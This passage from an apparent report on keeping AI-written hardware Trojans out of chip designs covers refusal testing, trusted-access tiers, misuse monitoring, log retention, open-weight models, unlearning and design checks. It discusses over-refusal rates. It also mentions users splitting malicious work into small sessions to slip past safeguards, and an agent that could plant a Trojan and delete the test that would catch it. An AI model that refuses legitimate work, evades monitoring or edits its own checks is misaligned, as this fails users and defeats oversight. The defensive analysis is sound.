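Y has the smaller loss if 0.03*pH* < 0.41(1 − *p*)*B*. When 1% of requests are harmful, Y is better unless *H* is more than about 1,350 times *B*. A company that designs processors for millions of computers might reasonably put *H* above that threshold and choose X. A university that teaches chip design almost certainly wouldn't. The decision requires both error rates, and a test with only harmful requests measures just one of them.

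A test with 200 harmful and 200 legitimate requests is large enough to show that a model refuses almost half of its legitimate work, but too small to rank two models that both rarely comply with harmful requests. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% compliance rate from a 5% one, the company would need about 590 harmful requests for each model. A model that answered none of 200 harmful requests could still have a true compliance rate of about 1.5%.

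The harmful and legitimate sets should each include requests with and without security terms. If the harmful requests all mention Trojans and the legitimate ones all concern ordinary counters and memories, a simple word filter will get a perfect score. Some pairs of requests should involve the same circuit but differ in who has given permission or where the design will go. The legitimate set should include detection, removal, teaching and well-documented dataset projects. Reviewers can label the requests independently using the company's written rule. If they disagree about a request, as they might about the consultant's, the company should report its results separately instead of forcing it into one of the sets.

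Testers should send each request several times to see whether the model responds consistently. According to InternetUA, even security professionals verified by providers complain that the same request can get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on another. When testers calculate the margin of error, however, they shouldn't count ten answers to one request as ten separate requests.

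The scoring should distinguish full help, safe partial help, harmful partial help, refusal and plain failure. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, show why failure needs its own category. They had Google's Gemma 4 31B attempt 30 authorised security tasks five times each. It never refused, so its over-refusal rate of 0% would have made it look ideal for defenders, but it completed only one of the 150 attempts (0.7%).

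If a model does the scoring, it shouldn't be one of those under test, and people should check a sample of its decisions. When a harmful request produces RTL code, engineers should also simulate and synthesize the code on an isolated computer, then delete it or store it securely. These tests would show how many of a model's compliant answers contain a working Trojan.

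## Deciding who gets access

A request alone rarely shows why someone wants a Trojan, so a provider can also check who is asking. With trusted access, verified users get abilities that the provider withholds from everyone else.

### Which abilities to restrict

A provider should restrict an ability if it helps attackers a lot and few honest users need it. Writing ordinary Verilog doesn't meet this test, because chip designers need it. Explaining how published Trojans work and searching RTL code for them don't meet it either, because textbooks also explain these Trojans and searching for them mostly helps defenders.

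The remaining abilities are inserting a working Trojan into a design, disguising one, and revising one until a particular detector misses it. The honest users who need these abilities are mainly dataset builders, auditors and contest entrants, probably few enough to check individually. An attacker who describes the Trojan as an ordinary feature may still avoid the check.

### What proof to ask for

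An identity check ties an account to a person, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but it doesn't reveal anyone's intentions. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

To confirm an applicant's employer, a provider can ask for a company email address and a business registration number. A reply from the company's head of security is better evidence, if the provider finds the contact details itself instead of taking them from the applicant.

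The applicant should also say which designs the project involves, who will hold the clean copies, and where the altered code will go. The provider can compare this description with what the user later does. For example, if someone who described 50 textbook circuits uploads a single confidential block, the provider has good reason to ask why.

The applicant also needs authorization from the design's owner. Anthropic requires in-house red teams (employees who test their own company's systems by attacking them) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. A rogue integrator would authorize its own Trojan, so for chip designs the provider should also ask the applicant to name someone outside the project who holds the clean copy. If the chip is for a single customer, the provider can also ask for that customer's agreement, which a saboteur would struggle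 to get.

### How long access lasts and how it ends

Access should end when the reason for it ends, which might be after three weeks for an audit or four months for a course. Setting an end date also limits how long someone keeps access after a change that nobody reports, such as an engineer's move to another employer. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's overview of its programme gives an end date for an approval.

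Both companies can end access early. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Individuals in OpenAI's programme can lose approval if they turn off the required account security, and must then verify their identity again.

When a provider withdraws access, it has to stop any running agents and cancel the user's API keys, the codes that let programs reach the model. Anthropic limits the danger of a forgotten key by making keys in its lowest tier expire within seven days, and it will stop allowing keys in that tier after 15 December 2026. These steps can't recover a Trojan that the user already has.

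### The programmes in 2026

OpenAI's programme began in February, when the company published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products. Anthropic started in April by giving 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations a model that it had not released to the public, as *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. In October, it announced that these organisations would move to the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

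By early December, the two companies offered five tiers between them:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals over 18 and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Identity or organisation check; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorized attacks and vulnerability research | Separate approval with stronger verification |
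| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Identity or business check, description of the work |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Record of security testing, background checks |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure | Authority to test such systems; review with the US government |

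By default, both companies allow only work on the customer's own security. Anthropic lets security firms apply separately for permission to serve clients. Those clients may see only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. The consultant with the unnamed client would therefore need two approvals from Anthropic before starting.

Access tiers can differ greatly in what they let a model answer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models answered requests for advanced attack work. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only with Red access, answered 95.0%. Blue access removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but not its refusal training, so the training alone blocked nearly all of these requests. A dataset builder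 could likewise find that an exemption from a filter changes little because the model still refuses.

None of the five tiers mentions chip design. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists hardware among the industries of about 150 organisations that joined in June, but the work it describes is finding and patching software flaws. Making Trojans for a detector could count as "detection engineering", which Defense Access covers, or as offensive work, which needs Red Team Access. OpenAI's contract terms allow research and education that don't enable real-world harm, which would suit a Trojan dataset, but the model may still refuse to write one. A chip company should get a written answer on whether its work is covered before it relies on any of these programmes.

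A good chip verification team may also lack the evidence that other applicants can use to support a request for Red Team Access. A testing firm can cite a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and an in-house team can offer certificates in penetration testing.

The published figures give only the size of the programmes. In April, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200. To judge the checks, one would also need to know how many people applied, how many the companies rejected, and how many approved users misused their access.

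### Permissions inside a chip company

A chip company can reduce the number of people who could sabotage a given block by letting each person change only the blocks they work on. Limiting what people can read is harder, because engineers need to see neighbouring blocks to connect their own.

An agent should have its own account instead of using its user's. An engineer who can edit six blocks can then give the agent access to one of them for a single task, and the company can see which changes the agent made. The agent should not be allowed to change the tests, the clean reference, the scripts that run the EDA tools or the permissions. If it could edit a block and its tests, it could add a Trojan and remove the test that would detect the Trojan.

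The right to propose a change should be separate from the right to approve it. Any engineer or agent assigned to a block can propose a change, but a second person who understands the block has to approve it, and the company builds the chip only from approved files. The approver can't be the person who ran the agent, or one person would control both steps. A second copy of the same model is also a poor approver, because whatever misled or corrupted the first copy may affect the second.

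An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose 20 engineers can change a block, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to sabotage it. The chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2.0%.

If sabotage required two willing engineers, the chance of it would fall to about 0.02%. But an honest approver can miss a Trojan. If approvers miss 30% of them, the chance that a lone saboteur succeeds is about 0.6% (2.0% × 0.3), far higher than the chance of a conspiracy. The company would therefore gain more from giving approvers time and training than from adding a third signature by someone who barely reads the code. The calculation assumes that engineers act independently, which is wrong if one recruits another.

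Some companies run models on their own machines to keep confidential designs in-house. They then have to control and monitor access themselves, as a provider otherwise would, with individual logins, records of use, and limits on who may replace or retrain the model. If the testing team needs a model that refuses fewer requests, the company should put that model on a separate server that can't write to production files.

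### A user with valid credentials

An employer check does little to screen out a chip company's own engineer who decides to sabotage its next processor, because the engineer's identity, employer and project are all genuine. Suppose that 99% of honest engineers pass the check, along with 95% of rogue employees and 2% of outsiders who pretend to work there. Passing then cuts the odds that an applicant is an outsider rather than an honest engineer by a factor of about 50, but it cuts the odds that the applicant is a rogue employee rather than an honest engineer by only 4%.

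In April, Anthropic's list of approved organisations for its restricted Mythos model did not keep out people who could use an insider's account. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a few members of a private chat group had gained access to the model, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity, and Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

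Anthropic's stricter tiers now require company-controlled devices and background checks, and only members of the team named in the application can join. This reduces the number of people who could misuse the access, but a background check won't identify a first-time offender. OpenAI makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their approved credentials, which gives an honest company a reason to supervise its staff.

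The most useful way to limit the six-year engineer is to restrict what the account can do. Ordinary design work doesn't require Trojans, so the account shouldn't be able to produce them. If the engineer joins the testing team, the account should work only on copies. The engineer could still write the Trojan by hand or use an open-weight model at home, in which case the company depends on the colleague who has to approve the change.

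Contractors are harder to supervise because they may use their own computers and model accounts, which the client can't monitor. The client can require them to use company devices and accounts, end their access on the last day of the contract, and review their code as carefully as anyone else's. If a contractor sells a finished block, the client doesn't see how it was designed and has to check the finished product.

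### People whom verification shuts out

Both companies let individuals apply only for the lowest tier, and OpenAI doesn't offer its programme in every region. In October, Anthropic said that it considered an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the applicant's access or compel the applicant to share it. Honest researchers in some countries can do little about such risks. Anthropic has since removed this explanation from its terms.

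Exclusion by nationality can affect even more people. In June, the US government barred foreign users, including those in the US, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so nobody could use either model, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The government let approved organisations return to Mythos 5 first. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the model was withdrawn, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Chip design teams often work across several countries, so a similar rule could split a team even if the provider could check nationality.

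Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Applicants also have little recourse when a company makes a mistake. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. The company once removed some individuals' access because of an error in its verification process, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

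OpenAI is trying to widen access. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That should help a water company more than a student who needs examples of hardware Trojans to develop a detector.

University sponsorship would help students get access. Anthropic accepts applications from universities and sets no default limit on the number of Defense Access users, so a university could apply once and add students under a professor's supervision. Independent researchers have no university to sponsor them, but a contest organiser or an established open-source project could vouch for them.

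A provider could also let people practise without a sponsor by supplying a set of public benchmark designs and writing Trojans only for those. Users would choose a design from the set instead of uploading one, which keeps out other companies' confidential code. The set should be more varied than Trust-Hub and contain only designs that nobody sells, although users would still learn techniques that work on other designs.

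### Three levels of access

A provider could combine these checks as follows. The time limits are matters of judgement.

| | Level 1: general use | Level 2: practice designs | Level 3: authorized testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Ordinary chip design; explaining, finding and removing Trojans | Also inserting Trojans into public designs that the provider supplies | Also inserting Trojans into a separate copy of a design that the user supplies |
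| Evidence required | An ordinary account | Proof of identity, or a sponsor who knows the applicant; a short project description | Proof of identity and employer; a named team; the owner's written permission; someone outside the project who holds the clean copy; the customer's agreement, if there is only one customer |
| How long it lasts | As long as the account | 12 months | Until the project ends, up to 90 days |
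| What ends it early | A serious breach of the rules | An attempt to get Trojans for other designs | A user leaves the team, the owner withdraws permission, or the altered copy enters a production folder |

The student who wanted Trojans in 50 open-source blocks could use level 2 and ask the provider to add any blocks missing from the set. The engineer with the "surprise test" would not get level 3, because nobody had authorized the work. The consultant could get level 3 after naming the client to the provider in confidence, if the client met the other requirements.

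A rogue integrator could meet every requirement for level 3 if its chip sells to thousands of customers, because there is no single customer to ask. For such a chip, the provider can require an outside auditor to hold the clean copy and compare it with the design the integrator sends to the foundry.

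## Monitoring use

Someone who passes every access check can still misuse the model, and most users of a general-purpose model never face such a check. Monitoring users' activity lets a provider find some of the people who misuse the model, sometimes early enough to keep a Trojan out of a finished chip.

### From log to alarm

Monitoring starts with a timestamped log of what the user sent and what the model answered. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. If the model works as an agent, a provider can also record which files it changed and which tools it ran.

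A classifier scores each exchange, for example from 0 to 1, on how much it resembles misuse. The provider sets a threshold, and any exchange scoring above it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more honest engineers. Some classifiers analyse the text, while others, known as probes, analyse the model's internal activity. After studying a year of banned accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover more signs of high-risk behaviour.

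Unlike a filter, monitoring can let the exchange go ahead and only record the alarm, which suits weak evidence because it interrupts nobody.

Classifiers have to use little compute because they run on every exchange. A larger model can then read the conversations they flag, and a person can read the ones that still look suspicious. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its safeguards. Some leads come from outside partners and public sources instead of classifiers.

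### Harmless parts of a harmful project

A classifier that scores each exchange separately can miss a project whose parts all look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, gives several examples. An Iranian user built spyware through free accounts in 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the user divided the work into smaller sessions. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow tried to get round European export controls with requests for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane".

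Work on a Trojan can look just as ordinary, because engineers routinely ask models to explain blocks and change conditions. The difference is that the finished circuit does something the specification doesn't mention. A single exchange doesn't contain enough information to reveal this, but a reviewer with the account's whole history can combine the changes and compare the result with the specification and the first version the user uploaded.

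Weak signs can also add up. Suppose each of the 40 requests in a project is 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest engineer. One such request means almost nothing, but if the requests were independent, all 40 together would give a ratio of

1.2⁴⁰ ≈ 1,470.

If one project in 10,000 is malicious, a ratio of 1,470 raises the probability to about 13%, enough to justify a closer look. But requests within a project are related, since an engineer who asks one question about a key register will probably ask ten more. If the 40 requests contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the ratio is about 6 and the probability stays below 0.1%. A program that added up the scores would flag people for working on a sensitive block for a long time.

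The review may have to cover several accounts. A small Russian team that used Claude to develop software for attack drones had nine accounts, and Anthropic found that the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. The average risk score across all nine would have looked harmless, so a provider should score the risk of each project as well as each user.

### What monitoring has caught

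Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that its automated safeguards and investigators had found. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises these findings in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing. IT Brew (2025) describes another case from the same month, in which accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups tried to develop programs that steal passwords and control other people's computers. The models refused the clearly malicious requests, and OpenAI disrupted the operation.

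Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use malware that uses AI while it runs. The May 2026 edition describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits. Any one of those prompts might have come from a defender, but the volume would stand out in a review of the account. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly using autonomous multi-agent systems. These systems produce far more text than a person could read, so more of the review has to be automated.

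A provider can monitor only its own service. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident that the group had used an AI model but didn't think it was Gemini, so Gemini's logs would probably not have helped. OpenAI found that attackers increasingly used several models, so each provider may hold only part of the evidence.

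Monitoring often catches misuse only after some damage has been done. One French-speaking hacktivist had broken into at least 14 of 42 target organisations before Anthropic disrupted the campaign. The campaign ran for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. A chip company could come under suspicion in the same way, so a reviewer should check for a stolen key before blaming its engineers.

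None of the software-attack or weapons cases in these reports appears to involve a hardware Trojan. The closest case in Anthropic's report is the drone team, which had Claude write low-level logic for the drones' programmable chips, but this was openly part of the team's own weapon and nothing was hidden from the chips' owner. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers looking for flaws in router firmware, which is software that runs on a chip, not the chip's design. OpenAI's 2026 reports are mainly about other subjects. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covers scams and covert propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, also covers propaganda, as does the October report described in Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

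This absence is hard to interpret. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, and a hardware Trojan would be both, so an investigator who found one would have had good reason to report it. But perhaps nobody was looking for one, and a classifier built to find malware may not recognise a malicious change in RTL code. An attacker might also have used an open-weight model.

The reports describe misuse that the providers caught, so they can't show what share of all misuse that was. A provider can estimate that share by having staff run invented Trojan projects through ordinary accounts. If monitoring found 45 out of 50, the true catch rate for projects of that kind would probably be between 78% and 97%.

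### One true alarm in 279

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Take an invented service that handles 1,000,000 requests about chip design, of which 20 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

true alarms = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false alarms = 999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only one alarm in 279 is true. Reviewing all the alarms would take one person about 836 hours at ten minutes each. For half of the alarms to be true, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.002% without missing more attacks than it does now, which would be difficult with a single classifier.

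The usual solution is to add a second check. Suppose it keeps 80% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the first classifier's:

| Stage | Malicious requests | Legitimate requests | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 20 | 999,980 | |
| After the classifier | 18 | About 5,000 | 1 in 279 |
| After an independent second check | 14.4 on average | About 100 | 1 in 8 |
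| After a second check that repeats some mistakes | 14.4 on average | About 245 | 1 in 18 |

An independent second check cuts review time from 836 hours to about 19, but the provider then misses 28% of malicious requests instead of 10%. The higher miss rate may matter less than it seems, because an attacker usually sends more than one request and the provider only has to notice one of them.

Real checks are seldom independent, though, because they usually analyze the same text. If the first classifier flags a request from someone building a Trojan dataset as an attack, the second probably will too. In the last row, 250 of the 5,000 false alarms come from dataset builders and auditors. The second check also flags 60% of those and 2% of the others, so 150 + 95 = 245 false alarms remain. More than half of these come from the dataset builders and auditors.

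Two language models trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes, and a person who can see the first score may defer to it. A better second check uses different information, such as whether the user has approved access for this kind of work or whether somebody at the company can confirm the project. The person who asks should then apply the same criteria as for any other dataset request.

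Outside tips are valuable for the same reason. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary company. For chips, a tip could come from a verification engineer who finds a circuit that nobody can explain. Such a tip can lead the provider to an attack that every classifier missed, which rechecking existing alarms can't do.

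### What happens after an alarm

Since most alarms are false, the first response should do little harm to an honest user. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for its Azure OpenAI service says that the company emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse. The customer can usually explain or fix the problem, but severe, repeated or neglected abuse may lead to suspension or termination. For possible hardware Trojans, a provider could use these steps:

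| Response | When it fits | Cost if the user is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| A question | The work is unusual, but an honest project could explain it | A short delay |
| A temporary limit | The user doesn't answer, or the answer doesn't match the log | Part of the project stops |
| A ban | A reviewer has good evidence of a Trojan that no permission covers | The user loses the tool and perhaps misses a deadline |
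| A report to the design's owner or the police | The Trojan may be heading for a product | The engineer faces an investigation and may lose a job |

Questioning the user also warns an attacker, so if the altered code may already be in a production folder, the provider should save the logs and contact the company before it writes to the user.

A ban stops further help, but the user keeps the code. A group in Yemen used Claude to write rocket guidance software, and by the time Anthropic banned its accounts, it had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. The operator of another banned service, which gave virologists covert access to Claude, was back within days. Telling a chip design's owner about a Trojan is therefore more important than banning the user, because the owner can still remove it before tape-out.

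The provider should contact the company's head of security rather than the account's administrator, who may be the engineer under suspicion. The report should name the block and the dates and include the relevant exchanges, so that the company can compare the current code with a clean reference. If the company is the suspect, as with a rogue integrator, the provider should go to the police instead, and could also warn the chip's customers if it knows who they are. Anthropic has made similar reports to authorities, other companies and victims in software cases.

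### Trade secrets and missing logs

RTL code is a trade secret, and a chip company may not want anyone at a model provider to read it. Many companies therefore buy services that keep no logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises approved customers that the company won't retain prompts or responses after processing a request, and that its staff can't review them. Without logs, a provider can't review an account's history. The existing safety checks for these customers assess each interaction separately, although OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks may be visible only across several.

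Anthropic at first kept every prompt and answer from its most capable models for 30 days, and could keep flagged ones for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*. The company expected this rule to be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the company was backing away from the rule by early September, after customers objected.

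Anthropic's investigations support its original position. The virologists' service had used a zero-retention channel to hide what its users were asking, and Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires retaining some data. Anthropic was defending an unpopular policy at about that time, so it isn't a neutral source. Still, a channel without logs does help people hide harmful projects, though it also helps many chip companies that only want to protect their designs.

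There are three main compromises:

| | Who can read the RTL code | Use against a rogue employee | Use against a rogue integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention by the provider | The provider's reviewers, for a limited time | Good while the logs exist | Good while the logs exist |
| Logs held by the customer | The customer | Good, if the employee can't alter them | Poor, because the integrator controls them |
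| Automated review without human reading | Nobody at the provider | Moderate | Moderate, if the integrator can't switch it off |

Thirty days is a short time to keep records of exchanges about chip design. If a verification team finds a Trojan after six months, the provider may have already deleted the exchanges that its classifier failed to flag, which are the ones investigators need most.

Companies can avoid this problem by keeping their own logs until long after tape-out. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the replacement that Anthropic announced in September, companies that don't want Anthropic to hold their data would keep it on their own servers or with particular cloud providers. Willing writes that the system should eventually combine the privacy of zero retention with Anthropic's more sophisticated safeguards.

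In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated review that looks for patterns across interactions. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* explains that the system gives OpenAI only limited safety signals. The content stays on the customer's computers or under encryption keys that the customer controls.

Without human reviewers, the provider has to act on alarms that may be mostly false. Microsoft warned customers in 2025 that detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews the content. If one alarm in eight is true, an automatic ban would block seven honest requests for every malicious one. The provider should therefore respond to an alarm by questioning the customer, and it can ask to see the exchanges about one block of the chip instead of the whole design. An honest company could agree to that under a confidentiality agreement. If a company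 refuses, that proves little, because honest companies also have secrets, but the provider could reasonably limit work on that block until it gets an answer.

An integrator that holds its own logs could delete or rewrite them before anyone asks to see them. To detect this, the provider can keep a hash of each exchange, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. The hash doesn't reveal the design, but an investigator can use it to check whether the integrator's log is complete and unaltered. If a log is missing, the investigator still can't use the hash to recover what the integrator asked for. For chips that sell to many customers, the outside auditor who holds the clean copy could also hold a copy of the logs.

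## Open-weight models and checks on the design itself

The maker of an open-weight model can't monitor or suspend someone who has downloaded it, or correct a weakness in their copy. Chip companies therefore also need to check the design itself, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### What remains after a download

The maker of an open-weight model can still set rules for its use through a licence. According to TechInformed, the licence for Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, permits modification, and some of its conditions don't apply to companies that use the model only internally.

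An open-weight model keeps its refusal training when it is downloaded, but further training can weaken those refusals, sometimes even when the user only wants the model to write better Verilog. Downloaded copies lack the filters and identity checks of a hosted service, and Forkast points out that they can run on computers with no outside connection.

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so few people could run it at home. A rogue engineer would have to rent servers, use their employer's, or settle for a smaller model.

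According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The institute warned that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If the gap is similar for chip design, restricting an ability in a hosted model may delay attackers by less than a year.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing data

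The maker of an open-weight model has the most control before release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 23 October 2026, and the weights were public by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding work. It said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

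Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts to measure their effect. In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run arbitrary code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
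| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The scores come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Cutting those skills doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. According to Moonshot's own figures, an attacker could also download a better hacking model from DeepSeek.

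Even the 9.5-point difference may be partly luck. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. The number of tasks could also be a multiple of 21, but if it was only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts, which could easily happen by chance.

The test reveals almost nothing about hardware Trojans. It involved exploiting existing software flaws, whereas inserting a Trojan means adding a new circuit to a working design. That takes general skill with RTL code, which Moonshot had no reason to remove. Moonshot lists chip design among K3's abilities. K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, probably enough for all 28,500 lines of the processor's code, which the Georgia Tech team had to search file by file.

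Removing text about hardware Trojans might have little effect on an attacker who can describe the circuit in ordinary design terms. It could also make the model worse at recognising Trojans, which would hurt defenders. A developer could test for both effects by copying Moonshot's comparison, training one version with the hardware security material and one without, then measuring how well each inserts and finds Trojans.

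### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove something a model learned in training, and it takes much less computation than retraining from scratch. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested it on models that write Verilog in *SALAD*. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary designs mixed with 835 malicious ones, then tried to remove what it had learned from the malicious ones.

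Training normally reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the examples. Unlearning uses two sets of examples, one to retain and one to forget, and adjusts the parameters to minimise

*L* = *L*(retain) − *λL*(forget).

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the malicious designs badly, and *λ* sets the weight of this goal relative to keeping the model's other skills. The six methods in the study worsen these predictions in different ways. For example, gradient ascent pushes up the loss on the malicious designs, while SimNPO does so more gently.

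To measure forgetting, the team compared the model's answers with the malicious designs. They took the longest sequence of words that appeared in the same order in both and divided its length by that of the original design. This score was 94% before unlearning. Gradient ascent cut it to 3%, and SimNPO to 72% after one round.

A clean model, which had never trained on the malicious designs, scored 74%. Most of the text in a malicious design is ordinary Verilog, so any competent model will reproduce a lot of it. The score of 3% after gradient ascent suggests that the model had forgotten how to write the ordinary parts too. In a related experiment, where the models had to forget leaked test answers, gradient ascent reduced the score on VerilogEval from 43 to 0 after three rounds, while SimNPO reduced it to 32. The paper first calls gradient ascent one of the best methods for erasing malicious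 code, but its final comparison favours SimNPO because the result is closest to the clean model.

Matching text is also a poor measure of danger, because a model that no longer reproduces a particular Trojan may still write a different one. Wang and colleagues did not test whether further training, which anyone who has downloaded the model could try, would bring the old Trojans back.

Unlearning is therefore more useful for repairing poisoned models than for stopping people who request Trojans. A company that discovers which training examples were poisoned knows what the model should unlearn. There is no comparable set of examples for the general ability to write Trojans, because that ability is mostly the ability to write Verilog.

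### Five checks on the design

| Check | Catches | Misses | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a clean reference | Changes made since the trusted copy | A Trojan already in that copy | A trusted copy, and someone to explain each difference |
| Formal verification | Violations of a stated property, even with a rare trigger | Harm that no property covers | Precise properties, specialists and computing time |
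| Trojan detector | Code that resembles known Trojans | Unfamiliar Trojans | Varied examples, and people to review alarms |
| Change records | Changes with no known author or approval | A Trojan in a change that looks routine | Records that engineers and agents can't alter |
| Independent approval before manufacture | Late substitutions and unexplained circuits | Whatever the approver overlooks | Time, and the authority to delay the tape-out |

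These checks apply only until the design goes to the foundry. Detecting a Trojan added during manufacture requires tests on the finished chip, some of which also need a chip known to be clean (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024, *TrojanWhisper*).

### Comparing with a clean reference

The simplest comparison lists every line that differs between two files. It is fast, but it also flags harmless rewording. An equivalence checker ignores wording and compares what the circuits do, using a mathematical solver to look for any input that makes their outputs differ. The solver covers all possible inputs instead of a random sample, so a rare trigger does much less to hide a malicious change.

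An equivalence checker can still miss a payload that doesn't change the outputs, such as one that leaks a key through the chip's power use. It also can't distinguish a Trojan from a new feature, since both change what the circuit does. After each legitimate update, someone has to explain the remaining differences and approve a new reference. A block bought from an outside supplier may have no clean reference, and a new block has only its specification.

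When the original design is available, language models can help explain how an altered version differs from it. Rostami and colleagues planted 50 flaws in versions of OpenTitan and gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of the lines that had changed. The models found 83.3% of the flaws, and 67.2% of their reports were correct. Other detectors, which received the full altered code and could look up related code from the original project, found 75 to 77% of the flaws.

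The team then rewrote the code without changing its function, which added many harmless differences. The models that received the changed lines found 54.3% of the flaws, and only 15.5% of their reports were correct. They made more than five false reports for every true one, compared with about one false report for every two true ones before. The widely quoted fall of about 78% refers to the share of reports that were correct, while the share of flaws found fell by about a third.

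The results fit the team's explanation that the models were only comparing texts, but they don't prove it, because the rewriting was designed to mislead language models and might also confuse a model that was reasoning about the circuit. A more direct test would give the models unfamiliar code with no original to look up. Most of the flaws were weaknesses such as poor access control, so the 83% figure doesn't measure how often the models detect Trojans with hidden triggers.

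For a company with a clean reference, though, comparing texts is a perfectly good way to find a change.

### Formal verification and VeriChat

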